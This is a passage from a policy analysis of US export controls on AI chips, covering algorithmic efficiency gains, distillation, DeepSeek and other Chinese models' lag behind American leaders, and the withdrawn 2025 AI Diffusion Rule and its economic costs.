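The rates in the table also suggest how far the controls would have to expand. Suppose BIS allows unlimited sales of chips with a TPP below 4,800, and wants a rival to need as many of them for a given capability in three years as it does today. BIS would have to cut the limit to about 1,240 at the slowest rate in the table, and to about 180 at the threefold rate. Either limit would restrict ordinary consumer electronics, including Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020. A limit on a customer's total computing power, such as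 the 12,000,000 TPP in the November 2026 rule on rented chips, avoids restricting these products but also becomes outdated. That limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and at the threefold rate the model in the example would fit under it after about two years.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training helps the leaders as well as those trying to catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

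performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

The function fₕ converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function fₐ converts those operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. An improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a better model, so the developers who already spend the most can reach levels of performance that no one has reached before.

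Suppose that a capability takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train with today's methods. A rival can afford 10²⁵ operations and an American company can afford 10²⁶, so only the American company can build the model. A year later, better algorithms have cut the requirement to 10²⁵, and the rival can build it too. If the American company has meanwhile increased its own computation fivefold, it can train a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations with the old methods. The rival can manage the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁵. **In the same year, the rival has gained the capability and the American lead in computation has grown from tenfold to fiftyfold.**

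A fivefold annual increase in training computation is realistic. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about that fast since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Scharre assumed that computation would grow only about 3.3-fold a year. A rival that cannot increase its chip supply at the leaders' pace falls further behind them, even as it catches up with their older models.

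Because the amount of hardware needed for a given capability keeps falling, export controls can't deny that capability permanently, but the leading developers can still extend their lead. Gains that depend on scale strengthen the lead because the largest developers benefit most. Secrecy also strengthens it. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Rivals can still rediscover a secret method or hire someone who knows it.

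A lead in computing power can also lose its value when performance on a task nears its ceiling. Computers have recognized handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a hundred times more computing power gains almost nothing at that task. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, developers with fewer chips eventually reach it too. A stronger model might still help with defense, for example by finding flaws in software before attackers do. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that a stronger model can defend against every threat, since even an excellent model for predicting how proteins behave might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

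Some worrying models need so little computation that chip controls hardly affect them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, which a single H100 could do in about three days at the speed assumed above. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold because similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon, not because AlphaFold itself is dangerous.

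Both aims fail if a leading developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then copy the model without training it. Scharre reports that developers released open equivalents of GPT-3 after 14 months and of GPT-3.5 after seven. He notes that Chinese laboratories could download such models, and recommends combining controls on chips with controls on the most capable trained models.

The falling threshold also defeats neither aim if a government wants to deny rivals a capability only until it has prepared for the threat, for example by fixing vulnerable software or stockpiling vaccines. Pilz and colleagues call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to malicious actors a critical period for such work. If the preparations take two years and the controls delay rivals by three, the controls succeed even though they eventually stop working. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri's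 conclusion that the controls must keep growing does not apply to a policy with an end date.

### Computation when a model runs

All the estimates so far are for training. Many newer models also use a lot of computation after training, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improves a model about as much as ten times more training computation would, but makes its answers much more expensive. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' training budget could make up the difference this way, although the leaders can use the same technique.

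Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this shift threatens rules, including US chip controls, that treat the scale of training as the main source of capability. His argument is more convincing for rules like the EU's threshold, which counts training operations. Chip controls restrict the hardware for both training and reasoning, so they remain partly effective if the work moves from one to the other. But they have to cover the right chips, because a chip that is weak at training, like the H20, can be excellent at running models.

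How much hardware a developer needs to run a model depends on how many people will use it. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight. If a model has 100 billion weights and writes 100,000 tokens to solve a hard problem, it needs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 50 seconds on one H100 at 40% utilization. This is optimistic, because utilization is often lower when running a model. A small group solving a hundred such problems a day needs one chip for less than an hour and a half. A company solving ten million a day for its customers needs about 5,800 chips.

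Chip controls can therefore limit how widely China uses advanced AI in its economy or armed forces, even after Chinese developers have learned to train it cheaply. This helps with the aim of keeping a lead over China. The controls do little to stop a terrorist group that has obtained a dangerous model, because the group needs so few chips to use it.

The price of running a model at a given benchmark level is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that it has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, because of competition, better chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models running on consumer hardware match the performance of leading models within a year. These models run on ordinary gaming cards, which governments can hardly keep from everyone who might misuse them.

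*The Price of Progress* attributes a gain of about threefold a year in the efficiency of running models to better algorithms, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. This matches the threefold estimate for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that the two numbers measure different things. It argues that the savings in running models come mostly from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one.

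### Small models trained on the outputs of large ones

Distillation works because a large model's answers are better training material than most raw text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that learned from the larger BERT and kept 97% of its abilities with about 3% of the training computation. This cut computation more than thirtyfold in a single step, compared with the 27-fold gain in the three-year example.

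Part of the saving comes from how researchers count computation. They usually include only what was used to train the small model and leave out what was used to train the large one before it. Published training costs, including DeepSeek's, can also leave out the contribution of a larger model. A comparison of published models that includes distilled ones may therefore show a big improvement in algorithms even though the total computation behind the small model has not fallen. The estimates mix the computation needed to reach a capability first with the computation needed to copy it from a developer who already has it, which can be far less.

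A rival under export controls cares mainly about how much hardware it needs to copy an existing capability. If it can query an American model over the internet, or download one with published weights, it can use the results of a training run it lacked the chips to carry out. Neither a chip's specifications nor its location would reveal this copying. The American company may see an unusual number of requests from one customer, but the rival can spread them over many accounts.

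Distillation alone does not give a rival the lead, because a model trained only to imitate another is unlikely to surpass it by much. If the leader kept its best model private, the rival would have to find another model to copy or do the expensive training itself. Distillation therefore weakens a policy of denying rivals a fixed capability more than it weakens a policy of keeping a lead. It can still shorten that lead considerably when companies sell access to their best models soon after training them.

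## Chinese AI models trained under the controls

In December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released V3, a model that came close to the leading American ones. It performed about as well on standard tests as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and anyone could download its weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number of chips used to train it as 2,048 H800s, fewer than smugglers allegedly moved through Malaysia in a single order. Nvidia could sell H800s to China until late 2023 because their slower links kept them outside the first rule.

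### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The whole training process took 2.788 million chip-hours. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, which is very low for a model of this quality.

Some people doubted the figures, but they can be roughly checked. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion weights for each, so it needed

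6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

To train DeepSeek-V3 in the reported time, each H800 had to sustain about 340 trillion operations per second, a realistic rate that is roughly a third of the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that training would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that V3 fits the known relationships between a model's size, data and cost.

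V3's training computation was a third of the EU's threshold and less than a sixth of Scharre's estimate for GPT-4. Since V3 is the better model, the computation needed to match GPT-4 fell at least sixfold in a little over two years. That is a fall of at least 2.2-fold a year, which is within the range of the estimates in the previous section.

The $5.576 million covers only V3's final training. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, but the experiments matter more for export controls because they need chips. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of R1, another DeepSeek model that took computation to train. A rival with only 2,048 H800s and none of DeepSeek's earlier results could not have built V3 in two months.

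### How DeepSeek saved computation

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that performed similarly or worse but took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. Most of the difference probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the neural network into small sections and sends each token to only a few of them. Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of text, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for each token, also 11 times as many as V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion.

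This design requires a lot of traffic because the sections are on different chips. DeepSeek found that its chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. Its programmers wrote a schedule that lets a chip calculate on one batch of data while it sends the results of another, which avoided nearly all of the delay. They also limited each token to four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for handling traffic. DeepSeek could therefore still train the model over slow links, though working around them took up some processing power and required a great deal of skilled work.

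DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit numbers. In theory this doubles a chip's speed, and in tests on smaller models it changed the training error by less than 0.25%. A chip's TPP is normally the same at both bit lengths, so the legal measure does not reflect this gain.

V3 is strong evidence against the 2022 rule, which allowed exports of the H800, but weaker evidence against a limit on processing power. If DeepSeek had been able to use only H20s, at the same utilization, it would have needed about 13,700 of them to train V3 in the same time. The Institute for Progress thinks a Chinese site could hold only about a fifth as many, or 2,700, before it counted as a supercomputer. With 2,700 H20s, the main stage of training would have taken about nine months instead of less than two.

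### *Whack-a-Chip*

Tencent had already trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), of the University of California, Berkeley, examined the code and documents that Tencent published with the model in November 2024. In *Whack-a-Chip*, they argue that better software lets Chinese companies overcome limits on hardware, and they call such controls futile in their subtitle.

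Tencent's documentation states that it trained the model on H20s. The researchers tested how much they could have learned from the code alone. The code calls a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, uses a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and turns on a fast way of moving data that Nvidia officially reserves for data-center chips. These clues rule out gaming cards and AMD's chips, but they can't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100. The only evidence that the chips were H20s is therefore Tencent's statement, which the company had no obvious reason to falsify.

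They also found that Tencent had used A100s for an image model, and that a research team linked to the company had used eight H100s for a model that generates video-game footage. The A100s may have been legal, since Chinese companies could buy them until 2022. The H100s are harder to explain without smuggling or rental, but eight chips fill just one server.

Hunyuan-Large shows that a rich company could train a good model on chips that the US government allowed it to buy. But Gupta and colleagues compare it only with other models whose weights are public, such as Llama 3.1, so they do not show that Tencent had caught up with the best American models. They also understate how much weaker the H20 is than the H100, putting it at three-quarters of the H100's performance when its total processing performance (TPP) is only 15% of the H100's. And they do not report how many chips or chip-hours Tencent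 used, so readers cannot calculate how much more it spent than it would have with H100s. If it spent several times more, the controls were a burden even though they did not stop Tencent from building the model.

They suggest that the US government regularly train models on restricted hardware to see what a Chinese developer could achieve with it, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

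By late 2026, the leading Chinese models were several times larger than V3. In October, the Beijing startup Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion weights, and made the weights public on November 4. Moonshot reports on its Kimi website that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model also beat GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

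Alibaba followed on November 16 with Qwen4-Max. The company says the model outperforms both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at coding (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). It has 2.4 trillion weights. Alibaba kept them private, unlike those of its earlier flagships (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

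### How far behind the American leaders?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. It counts back from the date a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high on another Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Kimi's weights were published. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

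Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, lags the frontier depend heavily on the tests used. It was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, puts it 2.2 months behind. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a lag of about eight months.

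CAISI used a statistical method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results, and looks for the American model with the same ability as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. That model was GPT-5, released in August 2025. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of the tests were not public. V4 Pro did about as well as the leading American models in mathematics contests, but on a private test of translating programs between programming languages it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

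Developers can prepare a model for a well-known test by training it on similar questions, but this is harder when the test is private. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models carry out cyberattacks. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. By the end of the year, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had found that the newer Kimi performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks.

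Two other estimates use broader data. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

| Source | Models | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | General index | 2 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General index | 2.2 |
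| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some private tests | 8 |
| AISI | Leading open models | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| Mozilla | Leading open models | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Leading open models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Leading open models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

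The sources even disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek-V3, and finds that it has narrowed since. *How far behind are open models?* puts the narrowest gap at the release of R1, a month later. AISI found that the gap on cyberattacks shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026 and has since held steady.

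Most of these sources compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best open models are Chinese, but Qwen4-Max is closed, so the comparison excludes it. American companies also have unreleased models, so the true lag may be longer.

All the estimates are far below Scharre's forecast of two to three years. But the forecast assumed that a restricted developer could get nothing better than an A100, while real Chinese developers had H800s, smuggled H100s and rented chips.

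### Evidence that chips hold Chinese developers back

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that in 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said money had never been the company's problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Orders from China's largest technology companies support his claim, including $16 billion of H20s on order in early 2025. But American developers also want more chips than they can get, so a shortage alone doesn't prove that the controls caused it.

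Differences in scale are better evidence. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) contrasts its 2,048 chips with rivals' clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands, although those rivals include the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, even counting smuggled chips. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms pursue efficiency and may give up some performance. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

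A gap of a few months may seem too small for such a large difference in hardware, but the two are compatible. Suppose that an American developer always trains with d times as much computation as a Chinese one, and that they have equally good methods. If the computation used by both grows by a factor g each year, and better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor a each year, then

lag in years = ln(d) ÷ ln(g × a).

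With the fivefold growth and threefold saving used earlier, a tenfold disadvantage produces a lag of ln(10) ÷ ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about ten months. A hundredfold disadvantage produces a lag of only 20 months. **When the technology moves this fast, even a very large lead in chips gives only a short lead in time.** Ten months is also close to the lag on private benchmarks, but this may be a coincidence, because national totals don't measure how much computation went into any one model, and the formula assumes that the Chinese developer's supply grows as fast as the American's.

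The way Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that more chips would help. The company gave Kimi K3 much more training in which a model practices tasks by trial and error, and reports that each addition of computation brought "stable, predictable returns". If so, the number of chips a developer has limits how far it can improve a model this way.

Running these models also takes a lot of hardware. If each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion weights takes one byte, one copy needs 3,000 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least 32 H20s. A company with millions of users needs many copies. But little direct evidence shows how many users Chinese companies have turned away for lack of chips, and their prices do not suggest a severe shortage. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

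Publishing a model's weights also means that whoever runs it has to find the chips. CAISI ran V4 Pro on H200s and newer Nvidia chips in a cloud data center, and a business in Europe could do the same. A chip shortage in China therefore does little to limit foreign use of an open Chinese model. With a closed model like Qwen4-Max, Alibaba has to supply or arrange the hardware for its users.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

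Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would do without the controls, and companies elsewhere are an imperfect comparison. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, but Raschka found that the company's open model Ergo was 175 days behind the leaders when Amazon released its weights in December 2026, almost three times as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. Access to chips is therefore not the only thing that determines a developer's position. But Amazon may have put less effort into its open model, so Ergo doesn't show how Moonshot would do with Amazon's chips.

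tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the sources of Chinese capability into two groups. One is homegrown: domestic computing power, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, and includes smuggled chips, distillation from American models, espionage and the help that American models give Chinese engineers. They think distillation deserves particular attention because its effect may be large and American companies could do something about it.

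The mix of causes matters for judging the controls. If Moonshot owes its position mainly to smuggled chips, better enforcement would set it back. If the main cause is distillation, better enforcement would do less, and American companies would have to restrict access to their models. If skill and data explain most of it, neither measure would help much. The lag alone is consistent with all three explanations. It also depends on how fast American companies advance, since a rival that learns from their models would have less to copy if they slowed down.

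Companies could keep using H800s and A100s for years after BIS banned new sales, so a rule's full effect appears only when those chips wear out or become uncompetitive. Chinese-made chips may replace them. *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story, reports that Alibaba's head expects the company's chip unit, T-Head, to make China's most powerful AI chips. Alibaba also aims to build 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032, more than 13 times the power that SemiAnalysis attributes to all the smuggled chips.

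Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese laboratories could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. The next year could provide better evidence of distillation's role. If the lag grows soon after American companies restrict distillation, while the chip supply stays about the same, distillation was probably making up for some of the missing hardware.

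### What each side can fairly claim

Critics can argue that the controls have failed to deny China advanced AI. On every measure here, developers in China matched American models within about ten months. These measures include the ability to attack computer networks, which is closer to what governments worry about than mathematics scores are. Moonshot then published the weights, so anyone in any country with a few dozen suitable chips can use the same capability.

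DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Large show what skilled engineers can do with limited hardware, but not what the same engineers would have done with ten times as much. The models therefore don't establish that the controls are futile, as some critics claim. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that the chip bans are a problem for the company.

Supporters of the controls can claim that the United States has kept its lead, and that a lead of a few months is compatible with a large advantage in computing power. It is harder for them to show that the controls produced the lead, because American companies were ahead before October 2022 and have had more money to spend on chips. Supporters have a stronger case on how many users China can serve and how many experiments it can run, since a chip shortage directly limits both, but public data on these are scarce.

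## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and the cost of wider controls

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the widest control on AI chips that the United States has adopted. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send an upper-tier chip to any buyer in any country unless an exception applied. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before sellers would have had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. But BIS explained its reasoning at length, and that reasoning helps show why the controls keep spreading.

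### Why BIS wanted licenses everywhere

Until then, buyers in much of the world could get AI chips without a license. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in such countries to buy controlled chips. If BIS adds countries to its list a few at a time, as it did in 2023, smugglers can move to a country that isn't on it yet. A worldwide license requirement removes that option, and BIS wrote that the requirement would give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. CNAS similarly argues that governments resort to blanket rules because they cannot see where chips go.

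Besides curbing smuggling, BIS now wanted to keep the largest clusters, and the models trained on them, in countries it trusted. Its earlier rules had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from foreign militaries. The Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to upper-tier chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No license for companies based in the group, if they certify how they will use the chips |
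| Middle | About 150 countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates | Small orders without a license; larger ones under a national cap or through an approved operator |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries, plus Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

The rule grouped companies by where they and their parent companies had their headquarters, as well as by where the chips were going. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary would therefore have been in the most restricted group even in Germany.

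### Three buyers

Suppose a university in Poland had wanted 400 H100s. Before the rule, it would have needed no license. Under the rule, it could have used an exception for small orders, which allowed each buyer a TPP of 26.9 million per calendar year. The White House estimated this at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The university would have had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller would have had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of the export. The seller would also have had to notify BIS of the shipment, because the order's TPP was above 3.2 million, or about 200 H100s.

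That is not much paperwork. The exception also excluded sales through distributors, so the university could not have bought the chips from a local dealer, which might have been a bigger inconvenience.

The exception's obvious weakness was that the limit applied to each buyer separately and relied on the buyer's certificate. Two shell companies could have bought all 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian smuggling case within their allowances.

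A French cloud company, for example, would have needed no license for data centers in France, but it would have had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies outside the top group or rent those companies enough computing power to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For very large orders, totaling about 16,000 H100s, BIS would also have required the certificate.

The French company could have applied to become a "universal validated end user" to build in middle-group countries as well. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide to the rule, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, describes an intensive application reviewed by several agencies, with requirements for physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and audits. Once approved, the company could have built data centers in any country outside the bottom group without a separate license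 for each, if it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site.

It could still have put no more than 25% of its AI computing power in the middle group, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. If it owned 100,000 H100s, it could have put 25,000 in the middle group but only 7,000 of them in Brazil, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance. An American operator would also have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

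A data-center builder in the United Arab Emirates that wanted 100,000 H100s would have had a harder time. It already needed a license under the 2023 rule, and the new rule also capped the whole country at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval until licensed sales reached the cap and refuse applications after that. The cap could double if the Emirati government gave the US government satisfactory security assurances, but this one order would have used all of the doubled cap.

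The builder's better option was to become a "national validated end user". It would have had to meet the same kind of security requirements and disclose any dealings with government or military organizations in China and other bottom-group countries. If a different company operated the chips, that company would have needed approval too. In return, the builder would have received its own allowance, separate from the national cap. This was set at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, 100,000 by the end of that year, and 320,000 in 2027.

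These programs are evidence that the controls were broad partly because BIS lacked information. Two companies in the same Gulf city could have had very different access to chips, depending on what each was willing to disclose and prove. BIS was offering narrower restrictions in exchange for better information, although it never found out how many companies would have accepted.

### Controlling the models themselves

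The rule also required a license to export the weights of closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Perkins Coie estimated that this was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time. BIS applied a presumption of denial to exports outside the top group of countries, because a thief who obtained the weights once could copy them indefinitely. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to extend the requirement to foreign models trained on controlled chips.

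BIS exempted models with published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, because such a model would not be worth stealing. If this second exemption had still applied in November 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, that release would have freed every weaker American model from control.

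The rule placed no new restrictions on using a closed model over the internet, so it would have done little to stop distillation.

### Objections and withdrawal

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it argued that the requirements would have burdened companies and stifled American innovation. It also objected to giving dozens of countries "second-tier status".

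Nvidia and Microsoft, which both had sales at stake, had made similar complaints. Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would control technology already common in gaming computers. That claim was misleading, because an exception let sellers ship gaming cards without a license to buyers outside the bottom group. Microsoft supported the security standards but wanted BIS to drop the numerical caps, which it expected to push middle-group countries toward Chinese suppliers.

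The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU, with ten member states in the top group and seventeen in the middle one. It argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Because goods move freely within the EU, the division would also probably have done little to prevent diversion.

Defenders of the rule thought smuggling justified a worldwide system. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, urged the government to keep the rule and make it stricter by lowering the limit for small orders, because smugglers could exploit it. It also wanted countries in the middle group with good security to have access to more chips. The caps would have been generous for most buyers, since few companies or universities need more than 1,700 H100s a year. They would have mattered mainly to governments and companies planning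 very large data centers.

BIS used a press release to stop enforcing the rule, but the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release legally counted as a rule. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a regulation to repeal parts of the rule but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

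Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule never covered sales to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, because those sales already needed a license before the rule.

BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule in November 2026, when it issued its rule on renting chips abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS can therefore extend the license requirement to another country without first extending its jurisdiction over chips made abroad.

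Withdrawing the rule did not clearly make things simpler for the Gulf builder. It removed the published cap but also the published route to approval, and each deal needed its own negotiation. According to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*, the permissions that the chip companies Nvidia and Cerebras received for sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia required a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar of chips.

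### Paperwork and waiting times

BIS expected the Diffusion Rule to add only 800 submissions, each taking 30 to 90 minutes. That estimate seems low for what Perkins Coie calls "arguably the most complex export controls" BIS had ever issued, and it excludes the cost of guards, audits and cybersecurity.

Export licensing figures give a better idea of the burden, though they cover all controlled goods, not just AI chips. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85% of them, in an average of 38 days, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. By 2025 the average had risen to 62 days and the number of applications processed had fallen by nearly 20%, according to BIS figures quoted in *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents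 American companies doing business in China.

Exporters report much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average review times above 180 days, twice the legal benchmark of 90, and 33% reported waits of more than 300 days. But only 31 companies gave substantive answers, nobody verified those answers, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. If the official average counts only finished cases, it understates waits because it omits applications that have been stuck for a year.

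The Diffusion Rule is unlikely to explain the longer waits, because sellers never had to comply with it. Soon after taking office, the Trump administration told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and Transport Topics reports that the pause lasted months. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff. She is a critic of the administration, but members of both parties have complained about the delays. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* describes a bill that would direct BIS to decide on applications within 90 days.

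However, the burden of wider controls depends partly on staffing. A worldwide license requirement would have been much harder on buyers if BIS had taken months to answer applications. BIS could reduce the harm to honest buyers by hiring more licensing officers, without changing which chips or countries it controls.

### Lost sales

Nvidia's accounts give the clearest figures for lost sales of AI chips. After the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, the company reported a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use and $2.5 billion in sales it could not ship that quarter. It forecast about $8 billion more in lost sales the next quarter. Nvidia had lobbied against the restriction, but it was legally required to give investors accurate figures. Its total revenue still grew between those two quarters, from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion, because buyers elsewhere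 wanted more chips.

Smaller suppliers may find it harder to replace Chinese customers. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to American companies when BIS added their Chinese customers to the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They compared these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

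Share prices of the affected suppliers fell about 2.5% below the level predicted from market movements, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company and $130 billion in total. Revenue, profits and employment also fell. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find enough new customers at home or in friendly countries to make up for those they had lost.

The $130 billion is a fall in market value, not lost sales, and it may not have lasted. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (2025), another New York Fed staff report, finds that affected suppliers' share prices later recovered. Investors may have stopped selling the shares, or they may have demanded higher returns for holding risky ones, in which case the recovery doesn't mean the harm was over. The $130 billion also comes from listings between 2010 and 2022, many of them in telecommunications and electronics, so it is not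 an estimate of what the AI chip rules cost.

Crosignani and colleagues also found that suppliers cut ties with Chinese companies that were on none of the lists, ending at least 50% more of these relationships than comparable exporters did and forming fewer new ones. They suggest that the suppliers feared these customers would resell to listed companies, which could make the supplier liable. If so, the CNAS problem affects private companies as well as governments. BIS had named particular buyers, but sellers who could not tell where their goods would end up treated a much larger group as suspect.

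### Do controls drive buyers to other suppliers?

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri warn that wider controls give foreign manufacturers a reason to stop using American parts. The evidence that Chinese buyers turn elsewhere is fairly strong. In the New York Fed study, listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and non-American companies that already supplied them earned more. One example in the study is ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, which sold more equipment to China until the Dutch government, under American pressure, also restricted exports.

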